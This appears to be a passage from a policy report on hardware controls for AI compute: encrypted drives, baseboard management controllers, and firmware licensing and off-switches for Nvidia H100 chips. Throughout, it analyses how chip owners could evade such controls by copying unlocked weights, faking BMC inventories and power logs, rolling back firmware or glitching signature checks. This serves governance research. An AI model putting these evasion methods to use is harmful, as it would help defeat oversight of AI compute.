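The drive needs this secret to recover the media key. The regulator encrypts the secret so that only the drive can read it, and the drive holds it in temporary memory that is cleared on a reset. Under L.O.C.K., the drive also generates a new key pair for receiving such messages at each cold start, so an owner who recorded the regulator's message could not reuse it after switching the drive off and on. The owner also cannot remove the regulator's condition and keep the data, because changing the set of required parties destroys the media key.

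This is much closer to a veto than an ordinary password is. But it is optional, and the owner normally sets up the drive. The owner can also erase the drive and start again without the regulator. Few drives in today's AI servers are likely to have the feature, since the standard is less than a year old and L.O.C.K. needs new circuitry.

### A 30-day lease on a 1,024-chip cluster

Suppose an operator has 128 servers, each with eight H100s and eight 3.84-terabyte data drives (about 31 terabytes per server), and every drive has the new multiparty lock. This is the best case for the regulator. The regulator checks each server's boot measurements, sends its keys, and promises to do so again in 30 days if the operator has followed the rules.

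On the first day the drives unlock and the operator starts work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a single 100-gigabit network link, which carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, copying it to an ordinary disk elsewhere takes

`2,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB per second = 160 seconds`

Copying everything on one server's data drives takes about 41 minutes, or 0.1% of the lease. A shorter lease doesn't help much, because the operator needs the data unlocked to use it.

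On day 30 the regulator finds a violation and withholds its keys. The drives stay open until somebody restarts them or sends the command to close them, because the standard's record for each party's condition has an on/off state and a list of resets that switch it off, but no expiry date. The operator can therefore keep the drives open by leaving the power on.

Eventually a server has to restart, and its data drives lock. The operator can then fit new drives, which cost far less than the server's eight H100s, and load the copy onto them. The operator can also reuse the old drives by entering the reset code printed on each drive's label. The code is meant for lost passwords, and entering it wipes the drive and makes it usable again. The server still starts if its operating system is on separate drives outside the lease, as on Nvidia's machines, and the H100s run as before.

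The regulator could try to prevent the copy by requiring a system image that doesn't allow file exports. Protection would then depend on the software instead of the drive, and the operator has physical access to both. Meijer and van Gastel mention a hot-plug attack on unlocked drives that others had already demonstrated. The attacker moves the drive's data cable to another computer while keeping the drive powered, so it stays unlocked.

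Detecting replacement drives is more practical. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes a NIST prototype that checks whether a server's components are the original ones. The prototype included Seagate drives that prove their identity and report their firmware. HPE's current servers can also authenticate some drives, but the operator chooses what happens when a check fails. A regulator could therefore learn that a drive had changed if the operator kept sending reports. Because drives fail and need replacing, a change alone would prove little.

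A key holder has control before the drive is first unlocked. If a developer ships encrypted weights to a data centre abroad and something looks wrong on arrival, the developer can withhold the key, and the recipient cannot copy the weights. Once the recipient has unlocked the drive, the developer has to rely on contracts and on the software that handles the weights.

### Theft, disposal and audit logs

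Drive encryption works well when the owner wants it to. Model weights are worth stealing, and a locked drive protects them if someone steals it from a data centre or intercepts it in the post. L.O.C.K. was designed against attackers as capable as a nation state, who might take a stolen drive apart or run their own firmware on it. Requiring a key from a remote server, or from two separate parties, makes it harder for one dishonest employee to open a stolen machine. None of this stops a hacker who breaks into a running server, where the drives are already unlocked, so a developer also needs to protect weights in use.

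Erasure is useful when operators retire servers, but cloud companies generally destroy their old drives because, as CHIPS Alliance explains, they do not trust existing erasure functions enough to let the hardware leave the building. Meijer and van Gastel found a reason for this caution in the 840 EVO. Solid-state drives spread writes across the chips to reduce wear, so when a user set a password, the drive sometimes kept the old, unprotected copy of the media key. This happened about once in 20 updates, and the old copy typically survived for up to a week of office use.

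L.O.C.K. deals with leftover copies by making every media key depend on two other keys inside the drive. The drive derives one of these from a seed stored in fuses that only the key-handling hardware can read. Destroying either key makes all the drive's data unreadable, and the drive can report that the key has been destroyed. The Trusted Computing Group published a related feature, Epoch Key Purge, in August 2026. A regulator that ordered a company to delete a model could use such a report as evidence about particular drives, though the company might have copies of the model elsewhere.

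The remaining use is protecting audit logs, such as records of training runs that a developer keeps for inspectors but doesn't want competitors to learn from. Encryption keeps these records confidential if a drive goes missing. With a multiparty lock, the operator could give an inspector one of the keys, so that neither could open the records alone after a restart.

Anyone who can unlock the drive can rewrite a log stored on it, so encryption alone does not make the log trustworthy. XTS, the usual encryption method for drives, does not detect tampering either. Meijer and van Gastel exploited this on the T5 by saving a copy of its encrypted settings, setting a password, and restoring one 16-byte block to its old value, after which the drive unlocked. To detect later changes to the log, an auditor would need each entry to include a hash of the previous one, and would need to regularly receive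 the latest hash to check the file against.

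## Baseboard management controllers

The baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps working while a server is running, when boot checks and drive locks have little effect. It can list the server's accelerators, measure how much power the server draws and switch the server off. A regulator could in principle use it to count chips, estimate how hard they are working and stop them.

### Functions and network

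The BMC on most servers is a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED that runs its own operating system and has its own network address. On servers from Supermicro, a large maker, an administrator can use the BMC to turn the server on and off remotely, according to the company's *BMC User's Manual* as of December 2025. The administrator can also open a remote console, which shows the server's screen and passes on keystrokes, or install a new operating system from a disc image loaded over the network. The BMC also updates firmware, lists the installed parts, keeps an event log, and monitors temperatures, fans, power draw and Nvidia accelerators.

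Programs send these commands through one of two interfaces, and most BMCs support both. IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface) is the older one, and its current version dates from 2004. Redfish, the newer standard, uses ordinary web protocols, so a program can request a server's power draw much as a browser requests a page.

Administrators usually put BMCs on a separate management network. Some servers have a dedicated port for this network, and others let the BMC share a port with the host. Either way, the operator owns the cables and switches and decides who can connect.

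Many servers have an internal channel, known as KCS, that lets someone with administrator rights on the host send commands to its BMC without using the network or a BMC password. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* includes advice to turn it off where nobody needs it, and Supermicro's BMCs have a setting that restricts it. As long as the channel is open, the owner could still send commands to the BMC even if a regulator held the only password.

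### Firmware checks and OpenBMC

An attacker who controls the BMC controls much of the server, so server makers sign its firmware. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* explains that the BMC checks the signature and a rollback number before it installs an update. The design follows NIST SP 800-193, a guide for manufacturers on protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering a good copy. Supermicro provides two backup images for recovery.

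The root of trust for these checks is either permanent code in the BMC chip or a separate chip such as Google's Titan, which can keep the rest of the server from starting until it has checked the boot firmware.

Some operators use OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, instead of the server maker's BMC software. Network World reports that Google, Intel, Nvidia's BlueField network cards and Supermicro's newest servers use it. An operator that builds its own version can also sign it, and the firmware check then accepts only the operator's code. Large cloud companies own most AI computing power, so for a good share of the world's accelerators, the regulated company may be able to rewrite the BMC software at any time.

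### Counting accelerators by serial number

The BMC gets information about accelerators over slow management links inside the server, without help from the operating system. On Nvidia's eight-chip boards, a small controller collects data about the chips and passes it to the BMC. The BMC's inventory can include each chip's model, serial number and firmware version.

In the earlier example of a cluster of 128 servers with 1,024 H100s, a regulator could collect the inventories every month and compare them with sales records. This would show if a chip had disappeared, if one serial number appeared at two sites, or if chips sold to one company had ended up with another. It would cost far less than sending an inspector to read labels.

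A serial number in such a list is only text. An operator who can install its own BMC firmware can make the BMC list chips that are no longer in the building. Even without changing the BMC, an operator can run an ordinary program that answers Redfish requests with any list. As with boot measurements, signed replies from the accelerators themselves would be better evidence.

Supermicro also offers remote attestation, which checks a server against the company's own record of it. Customers can use signed certificates for the components and firmware to compare a delivered machine with what left the factory. This is meant to reassure them that nobody altered the server in transit. It could also help a regulator, because the manufacturer holds the original record and the operator cannot secretly change it. But data centres replace failed parts, so a mismatch would need an explanation and would not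 prove a violation.

If the operator unplugs the management network, the inventories stop arriving but the accelerators keep computing. One server could stop reporting for many innocent reasons, but if all 128 stopped, that would justify a visit, provided the regulator has the right to make one.

### Power records as a ceiling on computation

Supermicro's BMCs show the current power draw and keep past values, and neither function needs an extra licence. Energy use puts a rough ceiling on how much computing the accelerators can have done. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, or 700 joules a second:

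`989 × 10^12 ÷ 700 ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule`

At full power for 30 days, the cluster's 1,024 accelerators would use about 1.86 × 10^12 joules (516 megawatt-hours). They could therefore perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations that month, roughly a quarter of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. If they used only a fifth of that energy, the maximum would fall to about 5 × 10^23.

A real training run performs fewer operations than the ceiling, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But a run could also exceed the ceiling, because chips can do more work per joule below full power, and an H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers. A regulator would need to allow a generous margin.

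Total energy use doesn't reveal the purpose of the work, since training a model and running one for customers can both keep accelerators busy. Petrie and Aarne think that patterns in power use could help distinguish types of work, and mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements. Ordinary BMC readings are probably too coarse for this, so distinguishing them this way would need a separate sensor.

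The BMC stores its history of power consumption in a file. The operator could alter the firmware that writes the file, erase the history or change the BMC's time source. Petrie and Aarne consider power consumption difficult to falsify without physical modifications, which is true of the current itself but not of this history.

A regulator could catch large falsehoods by comparing the servers' power records with the building's electricity meter. At the 10.2-kilowatt maximum for a DGX H100, the 128 servers would draw 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the BMCs together reported half of that while the meter showed all of it, the regulator could ask the operator to explain the difference. The comparison would miss one hidden server, because a server adds less than 1% to the total and cooling needs change by more than that with the weather.

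Unplugging the management network harms this use less than the other two, because the BMC keeps recording and the regulator can request the missing days' records later. By then, though, the BMC may have overwritten some of them, and the operator will have had time to edit the rest.

### Remote power-off

Redfish has a standard command that cuts a server's power without waiting for the operating system to shut down. It works even if the operating system has crashed or an administrator has set the system to ignore shutdown requests. Supermicro also sells power capping, which limits a server's consumption and would slow the accelerators without stopping them.

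Suppose the regulator has an account on all 128 BMCs and orders a shutdown. The servers stop within seconds, and the training run loses any progress since its last checkpoint. A technician can then press the power buttons and resume the run. The regulator could send the command again, but the operator administers the BMCs and may have deleted the regulator's account by then. An operator who expects the order can block it by unplugging the management network beforehand. The regulator also could not rely on a BMC's report that its server is off, because the operator could fake that report as easily as an inventory.

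For a remote off switch to work even when the BMC is disconnected from the network, the BMC would have to cut the power unless it regularly received permission to continue. This needs no new hardware, but it does need new BMC firmware, signed by the server maker or, if the operator runs its own build, by the operator. The operator could still get around the switch by moving the eight-accelerator board to a server with an ordinary BMC.

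Remote power-off is much harder to evade when the target doesn't own the server. Companies that rent out whole machines normally keep control of the BMCs and give the customer access only to the host. A government could order such a provider to cut off a customer, who would have no way to restore the power. This requires the provider's cooperation, but unlike a smuggler, the provider has a legitimate business that it could lose by refusing.

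### A replaceable control card

On some newer servers the BMC is on a plug-in card, which a data-centre operator can replace without replacing the motherboard. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for such cards, which carry the management and security components that other servers have soldered to the motherboard. Nvidia's NVL72 uses a version about 10% smaller than the standard one but with the same electrical connections.

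Petrie and Aarne suggest repurposing this card, or replacing it with one designed to check compliance, as one way to build their flexHEG system. The card's main advantage is that it is easy to swap. The accelerators' speed doesn't depend on it, so changing it is less likely to disrupt work. The card already has access to readings such as the board's power use. It plugs into PCIe, the standard internal connection for add-in cards, which may also allow it to read the accelerators' memory.

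A purpose-built card could sign its reports with a key that the operator doesn't hold, so the operator could no longer deceive the regulator with a program that imitates a BMC. The operator would instead have to interfere with the card, or with the signals that reach it, on every server it wanted to hide.

Petrie and Aarne's main reservation is that the card is off the main data path and depends on what other parts of the board report to it, so its readings may be easier for an attacker to spoof. Reading accelerator memory would not fully solve this. They point out that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake memory reads that pass through several components, and that Nvidia's confidential computing, a protected mode for running work, currently blocks other devices from reading that memory.

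Because the card is easy to swap, the owner can also put the original back once the inspector has left. A tamper-evident seal on the replacement card might deter a company that is subject to inspection. Stopping other owners from doing this would require changing the accelerators' firmware so that they run only with the replacement card installed.

### Configuration locks, intrusion switches and the password

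Server makers already sell features that block or detect changes to a machine's configuration. Supermicro's System Lockdown blocks all configuration changes, including firmware updates, and is part of the company's most expensive management licence. HPE's Server Configuration Lock records a fingerprint of the installed parts and firmware, and can require a password to start the server if they have changed. If a regulator set that password, the feature could keep a server from starting after someone removed or replaced an accelerator.

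The owner normally sets the BMC password and decides who gets an administrator account and who gets a lesser one. New Supermicro servers come with a unique BMC password, which the company prints on a sticker on the chassis, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Supermicro uses unique passwords to comply with a Californian law against shared default passwords. Its manual also has instructions for restoring the factory default. A regulator that changed the password would therefore also have to prevent a reset on a machine in the owner's building.

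Many server cases have an intrusion switch under the lid, and the BMC can record an event or send an alert when the lid opens. On Supermicro's servers, an administrator configures this remotely. The record can show an inspector that someone opened a machine between two visits. But technicians also open servers to replace parts, and an owner who controls the BMC can clear its log or turn off the alert. The owner can also hold the switch down while lifting the lid. An inspector would do better with a numbered seal across the case, since the owner cannot alter it remotely.

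### The security record

BMCs have had serious security problems for a long time. Nvidia security researchers reverse-engineered widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. According to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the firmware lacked basic protections that have long been standard elsewhere. AMI fixed the flaws after receiving the details.

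The researchers also used the BMC to take over the host's operating system and turn off Secure Boot. The NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned in joint guidance that attackers could use a BMC to disable both Secure Boot and the TPM (NSA, 2023). A host's boot checks are therefore only as dependable as its BMC. A regulator who requested TPM quotes might still notice that Secure Boot was off.

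Another flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software let attackers bypass the BMC's login remotely. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and on June 25 CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in that catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for US civilian agencies to fix affected products or stop using them.

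Supermicro's problem is more directly relevant to governance because it affected the signature check that keeps out unapproved firmware. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a flaw, found by an Nvidia researcher, that let an attacker install modified BMC firmware despite this check. Binarly, the firm that disclosed PKfail, then bypassed the patch. In September, Ivanov (2025) reported that a related flaw on other Supermicro boards also defeated the BMC's root of trust. Supermicro patched again, and Binarly bypassed that patch too.

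The third round of fixes came in January 2026. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) confirmed that the fixes worked and that they prevented a return to older firmware, but found that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. Supermicro reports in its *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the last two flaws affected more than 100 motherboard models and that it knows of no malicious use.

An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit these flaws, and a server's owner has that access from the start. For over a year, a skilled owner could therefore have installed BMC firmware that reported false inventories and power readings, while the server still appeared to require Supermicro's signature.

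In 2026 the researcher HD Moore, whose company runZero scans networks for vulnerable devices, presented 123 confirmed BMC vulnerabilities, grouped into advisories for eight vendors. The company lists OpenBMC and products from Dell, HPE and Supermicro among those affected. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) warned in September of critical OpenBMC flaws that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges. In April, Cisco fixed ten flaws in its BMC software, one of which let a remote attacker without an account gain administrator access, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026).

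Moore's scan found more than 86,000 BMCs with management services exposed to the internet, and 54% of them had at least one critical vulnerability, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). Of 126,761 BMCs inside company networks, nearly 29% had at least one.

A narrower scan by the Israeli security firm Lava found 36,872 BMCs answering IPMI requests on the internet. About two-thirds of them disclosed password hashes, which can be used to guess passwords, before login because of a weakness in IPMI itself that researchers documented in 2013. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reported that the exposed machines included modern servers at companies that rent out GPUs, some still using factory passwords.

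### One switch for a whole fleet

A regulator's remote power switch would have the same weaknesses on every server it covered. Today an attacker who wants to shut down AI servers at several companies has to break into each company's management network. If the regulator had an account on every BMC, or a key that every BMC accepted, the attacker would need to steal only that one credential. A hundred thousand servers like the DGX H100 can draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. Switching them all off at once could disturb the electricity grid as well as stop the work.

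The regulator could require two officials to approve each command, or give every site a different key. These precautions guard against theft and mistakes, but a flaw that bypasses the BMC's login bypasses them too. One flaw could also affect servers from competing manufacturers, because a bug in OpenBMC's login process affects every product built on it, as Network World noted.

The switch would also need a connection that security agencies tell operators to close or restrict. CISA (2023) ordered US civilian agencies to take management interfaces off the internet or put strong access controls in front of them, and its *Implementation Guidance for Mitigating the Risk from Internet-Exposed Management Interfaces* (2023) lists server controllers such as HPE's and Dell's. The order doesn't cover private companies, but Nvidia and runZero give similar advice to all operators. A regulator's relay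 inside the operator's network would avoid exposing the BMCs directly, but the operator could unplug the relay too.

The operator can send inventories and power records from the management network to the regulator on a schedule, without allowing incoming connections. Anyone who broke into the regulator's systems could then read the reports but not switch off servers.

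## The proposal to license AI chips by firmware update

Moving accelerators to another machine gets around boot checks, drive locks and management controllers, but the accelerators keep their own firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie proposed updating that firmware to add offline licensing, with a regulator issuing the licences. Petrie, who later worked on the flexHEG designs, wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver within a year, including to chips it had already sold. The scheme needs no new circuits, so it depends entirely on the protections the chips already have.

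### How an H100 checks its firmware

Several of an H100's small processor cores help start the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the start-up sequence in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's drivers and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which sets up the chip and manages its resources.

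On many H100s, a separate Microchip controller on the circuit board checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware before that processor starts. The processor's own permanent code then checks the firmware again, so modified firmware must pass both checks. The controller also manages updates to the flash memory that holds the firmware, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*). Some H100 cards, including one listed by the hardware reseller Source Code, lack the controller and have only the processor's internal check.

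Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, says the controller also provides rollback protection and key revocation. Revocation lets a card stop accepting a signing key, for example one that has leaked. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, a manual for its Jetson line of small computers, explains that the rollback counter can be a row of fuses. Software can change a fuse bit from 0 to 1 but never back.

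Nvidia appears to have used this protection on H100 boards already in service. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns confidential computing customers that once they have installed firmware 1.8.0 or later on an eight-accelerator board, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". It is unclear from the wording whether the hardware blocks the older versions or Nvidia only advises against them. The document gives no reason, but a security flaw probably explains the restriction. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a mistake in the firmware settings, affecting every version up to and including 1.7.1, that could let an attacker open unsafe debugging access. The flaw's severity score is only 4.2 out of 10, but debugging access would be very useful to an owner trying to disable a licence check.

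Each H100 can also prove its identity. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses during manufacturing, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. At each full reset, the chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It signs its reports with that key, and a chain of certificates links the key to Nvidia.

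The signed report has 64 records, each with a hash of something the chip has measured, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia publishes the reference values for these records and runs the service that verifiers use to check whether the company has revoked a certificate. A regulator that used these reports would therefore depend on Nvidia to identify genuine chips and approved firmware.

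Petrie wants the report to include the rollback counter too, because a chip can run new firmware while its counter still permits the old version. Nvidia already reports this for its switch trays, the units that connect accelerators in a rack. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* lists the trays' readings, which include hashes of the rollback and key-revocation fuses and a count of debug token installations. That count would also be useful to a regulator.

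### The licence and the meter

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, gives the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and has its own licence number. The regulator signs it. Once secure boot has finished, the chip works through a loop:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the device number matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible number, and the signature matches the regulator's public key.
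2. If there is no valid licence, it sends an error message and does no computation.
3. If there is one, it records the licence number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The owner can load several licences in advance, so that work continues when one runs out. The owner can also get licences for chips in a building with no internet connection by collecting their device numbers and emailing them to the regulator.

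The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and Nvidia's signature on the firmware prevents the chip's owner from replacing the key. The regulator decides who gets licences, but Nvidia could sign new firmware with a different regulator's key or with no licence check at all.

The Microchip controller protects the firmware in the card's flash memory, but Gu and colleagues explain that the driver supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware each time the chip starts, and that Nvidia normally bundles this firmware with driver releases. An owner could try to avoid a licence check in that firmware by loading an older driver, whose firmware also has a valid Nvidia signature. To prevent this, the check would have to be in the flash firmware, or the rollback counter would have to cover the firmware that comes with the driver.

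### How long a licence lasts

Petrie counts clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and every accelerator can count them. His example licence allows 10^15. The H100 card has a top clock speed of 1.755 billion cycles a second, according to Nvidia, so the licence lasts

`10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days`

A licence would last 10.3 days at the card's slower base speed of 1.125 billion cycles a second, but the chip would do no more work in total. At full speed, one licence covers roughly 5.5 × 10^20 operations with 16-bit numbers. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would use about 18,000 licences. Petrie intends the meter only to turn chips on and off, but a regulator could also use the licences to estimate how much computing each owner could have done.

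The chip has to remember which licences it has used, even without power and in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests spare fuse bits, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. Each licence uses up at least one bit, because a burned fuse cannot change back. The number of spare bits therefore limits how many licences a chip can use in its lifetime, and a chip with fewer bits needs longer licences. For five years of continuous use, or 1,826 days:

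| Spare fuse bits | Shortest workable licence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 277 | 6.6 days |
| 1,826 | 1 day |

With 100 bits, each licence would have to allow about 2.8 × 10^15 cycles.

Restarts make this worse, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power. If maintenance restarted a server once a month, each accelerator would use two 18-day licences a month and run out of bits in a little over four years. Licences would have to last about a month instead. A fault that repeatedly restarted a chip could also use up many bits quickly if the owner had a lot of licences loaded.

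The longer each licence lasts, the longer a chip can keep running after a regulator stops issuing new ones. An 18-day licence allows up to 18 more days, plus another 18 for each spare licence the chip's owner has stored.

Petrie proposes an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. At each start, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the owner sends the request to the regulator to sign. Each reply is valid for only one request, so the chip doesn't need a record of used licences. However, the chip must wait for the regulator after every restart.

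Signing the licences would be easy even if all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count needed a new one every 18 days. The regulator would sign about 400 million a year, or 13 a second. Deciding which owners qualify would take far more effort.

### The threats on Petrie's list

Petrie relies on the rollback counter to keep owners from returning to firmware without the licence check. The owner advances the counter when installing the licensing firmware, and a signed report confirms the change. But the counter blocks only versions below its current value. If a licensing release has an exploitable flaw, a chip whose counter still allows that release can keep running it after Nvidia publishes a fix.

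Signed firmware does have flaws. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports two that Nvidia fixed in its eight-accelerator H100 systems. One was in the accelerator firmware, and the other was in the board's management controller, where an attacker with administrator access to the BMC might have been able to run malicious code. Petrie proposes thorough testing before release, prompt fixes that advance the counter, and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately. These would help with owners who install updates. But an owner who had bypassed the licence check would no longer need licences, so the regulator could not force an update by withholding them.

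The device number stops an owner from using one licence on several chips, and the licence number stops a chip from using the same licence twice. Petrie prefers to record used licences in fuses because an owner could copy a record kept in ordinary flash memory and restore the old copy later, even if the record were cryptographically signed.

The meter is harder to protect. Someone with physical access could interfere with the wires that feed it, which Petrie considers difficult to prevent in general. He suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. An owner might also find a way to run work without triggering the check that compares usage with the allowance, so he would tie the check to operations that the chip constantly needs. He says only that the defence against an attacker disabling the halt itself depends on how the manufacturer builds it.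 Ansari reports that the H100 already counts operations, memory traffic and power use, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. Multiple signatures would not protect against theft of Nvidia's signing key, or against an Nvidia employee adding a backdoor to the firmware. Revoking a stolen Nvidia key would protect only the chips that received the revocation.

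Finally, an owner could save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. A year's supply of 6.6-day licences is only 55 files per chip. Petrie suggests that the regulator require a signed report that a chip has used its earlier licences before sending more. This works if the report is genuine, but an owner who had extracted the chip's attestation key could forge it.

### Fault attacks and the cost per chip

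None of these defences stops voltage glitching, which can make a signature check wrongly succeed. An attacker can also use a laser pulse instead of a change in voltage. Licensing gives the attacker more checks to disturb, such as whether a licence is valid or the meter has reached zero.

Nertney confirms that the H100's confidential computing protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie accepts that his design is also vulnerable to them, but expects them to require expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

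Whether that is enough depends on the cost per chip:

`cost per chip = development cost ÷ number of chips + work per chip + failure rate × chip price`

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $2 million to develop and $500 per chip in labour and equipment, and that it destroys 5% of the chips, each worth $34,000. Attacking ten chips would cost about $202,000 each, which is not worthwhile because it is six times the price of a legal chip. Attacking 10,000 would cost $2,400 each, about 7% of the legal price, which a large smuggler or a state could easily afford. If the attack destroyed half of the 10,000 chips, the cost would rise to over $17,000 each, so reliability matters more than the price of the equipment.

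The attacker's losses also depend on how long a successful attack lasts. An attacker who gets past only one licence check has to repeat the attack whenever the licence runs out, which is about 20 times a year with 18-day licences. If each attack destroyed 5% of the chips, only about 36% would survive the year. An attack that got modified firmware running would last longer, but the H100 checks its firmware at every start, so the attacker would probably have to repeat it after each restart. Shorter licences would therefore increase the attacker's losses, but the shortage of fuse bits favours longer ones.

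Once an exploit for a firmware flaw exists, using it on each additional chip costs almost nothing, so a licensing scheme might well fail this way first.

### Slowing a chip down, or adding a security module

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a version of offline licensing in which chips slow down instead of stopping. According to Ansari, a chip without a valid licence runs at about 1% of its normal performance. Ansari adds that RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, which sells licences to unlock features of some server processors.

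At 1% of normal performance, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would do about as much computing as ten normal ones. That is useless for training a large model, but the owner could still run diagnostics and see that the chips were intact. But 100,000 smuggled chips would together still do the work of 1,000 normal ones.

A licence could also limit just one function. O'Gara and colleagues discuss metering the data that passes between accelerators, which is a sign of training spread over many chips. Slowing this traffic would hinder large training runs while leaving single-chip work mostly unaffected. However, the chip would need a reliable way to measure and slow the traffic, and Petrie's simple on-off design avoids this requirement.

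Unlike Petrie's proposal, the CNAS design would force owners to install firmware updates. It puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current licence. If researchers found a flaw, owners would have to install the fix to keep using their chips.

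The module would need new hardware, so CNAS proposes working towards it in stages. In the short term, manufacturers would send firmware updates with simple licences to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, for places where inspectors can visit, and eventually chips that resist tampering without inspections. The firmware step is close to what Petrie describes. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licences, but Petrie argues that manufacturers should not make those decisions because refusing a customer is bad for their business. He would still let them distribute licences that a regulator has approved.

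### From prototype to rollout

Petrie estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, with a rollout in a year at best. He calls the development estimate rough because the chips' internal design is not public. He expects the work to be simpler than the cryptocurrency-mining limits that Nvidia added to gaming cards in 2021, because licensing firmware doesn't have to tell different kinds of work apart.

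Petrie's estimates remain untested more than two years later. In an April 2026 survey of governance mechanisms, Ansari rates hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas with no working prototype. Outsiders could demonstrate the licensing loop on an open development board, but not on an H100, which accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The lack of a prototype is therefore better evidence of Nvidia's priorities than of the difficulty of the work. Petrie also wants independent auditors and security researchers to test the firmware. This would take extra time, but it would be wise for code that can disable a chip.

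Delivering the update is fairly easy. Nvidia's *Version 25.10.1* release notes for the DGX H100 direct owners to download firmware from a support portal, and updating all eight accelerators takes about 12.5 minutes. But owners do not always keep their firmware current. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, two H100 users wanted to update because their firmware was too old for confidential computing. One of them later got the new version from their vendor.

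Nobody can force an update onto a chip from outside. A chip with old firmware keeps working, and its owner may have no connection to Nvidia. Petrie suggests three ways to press owners to update. A government could make the update compulsory, and Representative Bill Foster has proposed a chip-licensing bill. The Commerce Department could require the update of buyers who want to keep a "presumption of approval" for future purchases. Nvidia could also make it a condition of the warranty.

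These would probably work on large cloud companies, which are constantly buying more accelerators and can't risk losing their supplier, but they would not work on smugglers, who have no warranty or export status to protect. The accelerators that smugglers have already brought into China would keep running as before. Nvidia could pressure some of these owners by including licensing firmware in future drivers, but they could keep the old drivers and do without new features and security fixes.

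Most of the benefit would come from new chips. A factory can load the licensing firmware and advance the counter before a chip ships, so the buyer never has the unrestricted version. If total computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the first year would make up

`1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60%`

of all computing power by the end of it, and 84% after two years. This assumes that every manufacturer takes part. Petrie thinks they might have a reason to, if governments allowed them to sell licensed chips to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude. CNAS likewise recommends that the Commerce Department promise companies access to export markets in return for building the security features.

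### Off-switches inside new chips

In September 2025, Petrie proposed a new hardware design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He still calls the firmware design the fastest route, but warns that sophisticated physical attacks could target its single points of failure. The new design spreads the check over thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function nearby, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction.

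A block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip. If they approve, they return a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and reduces the allowance with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's results become faulty. The public key is part of the circuit itself, so the block has no secret for an attacker to steal.

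Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would come to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The number of blocks changes the odds for a fault attack. If an attacker could defeat any one block 99% of the time, and had to defeat 1,000 of them independently, the chance of succeeding with all of them in one attempt would be

`0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004`

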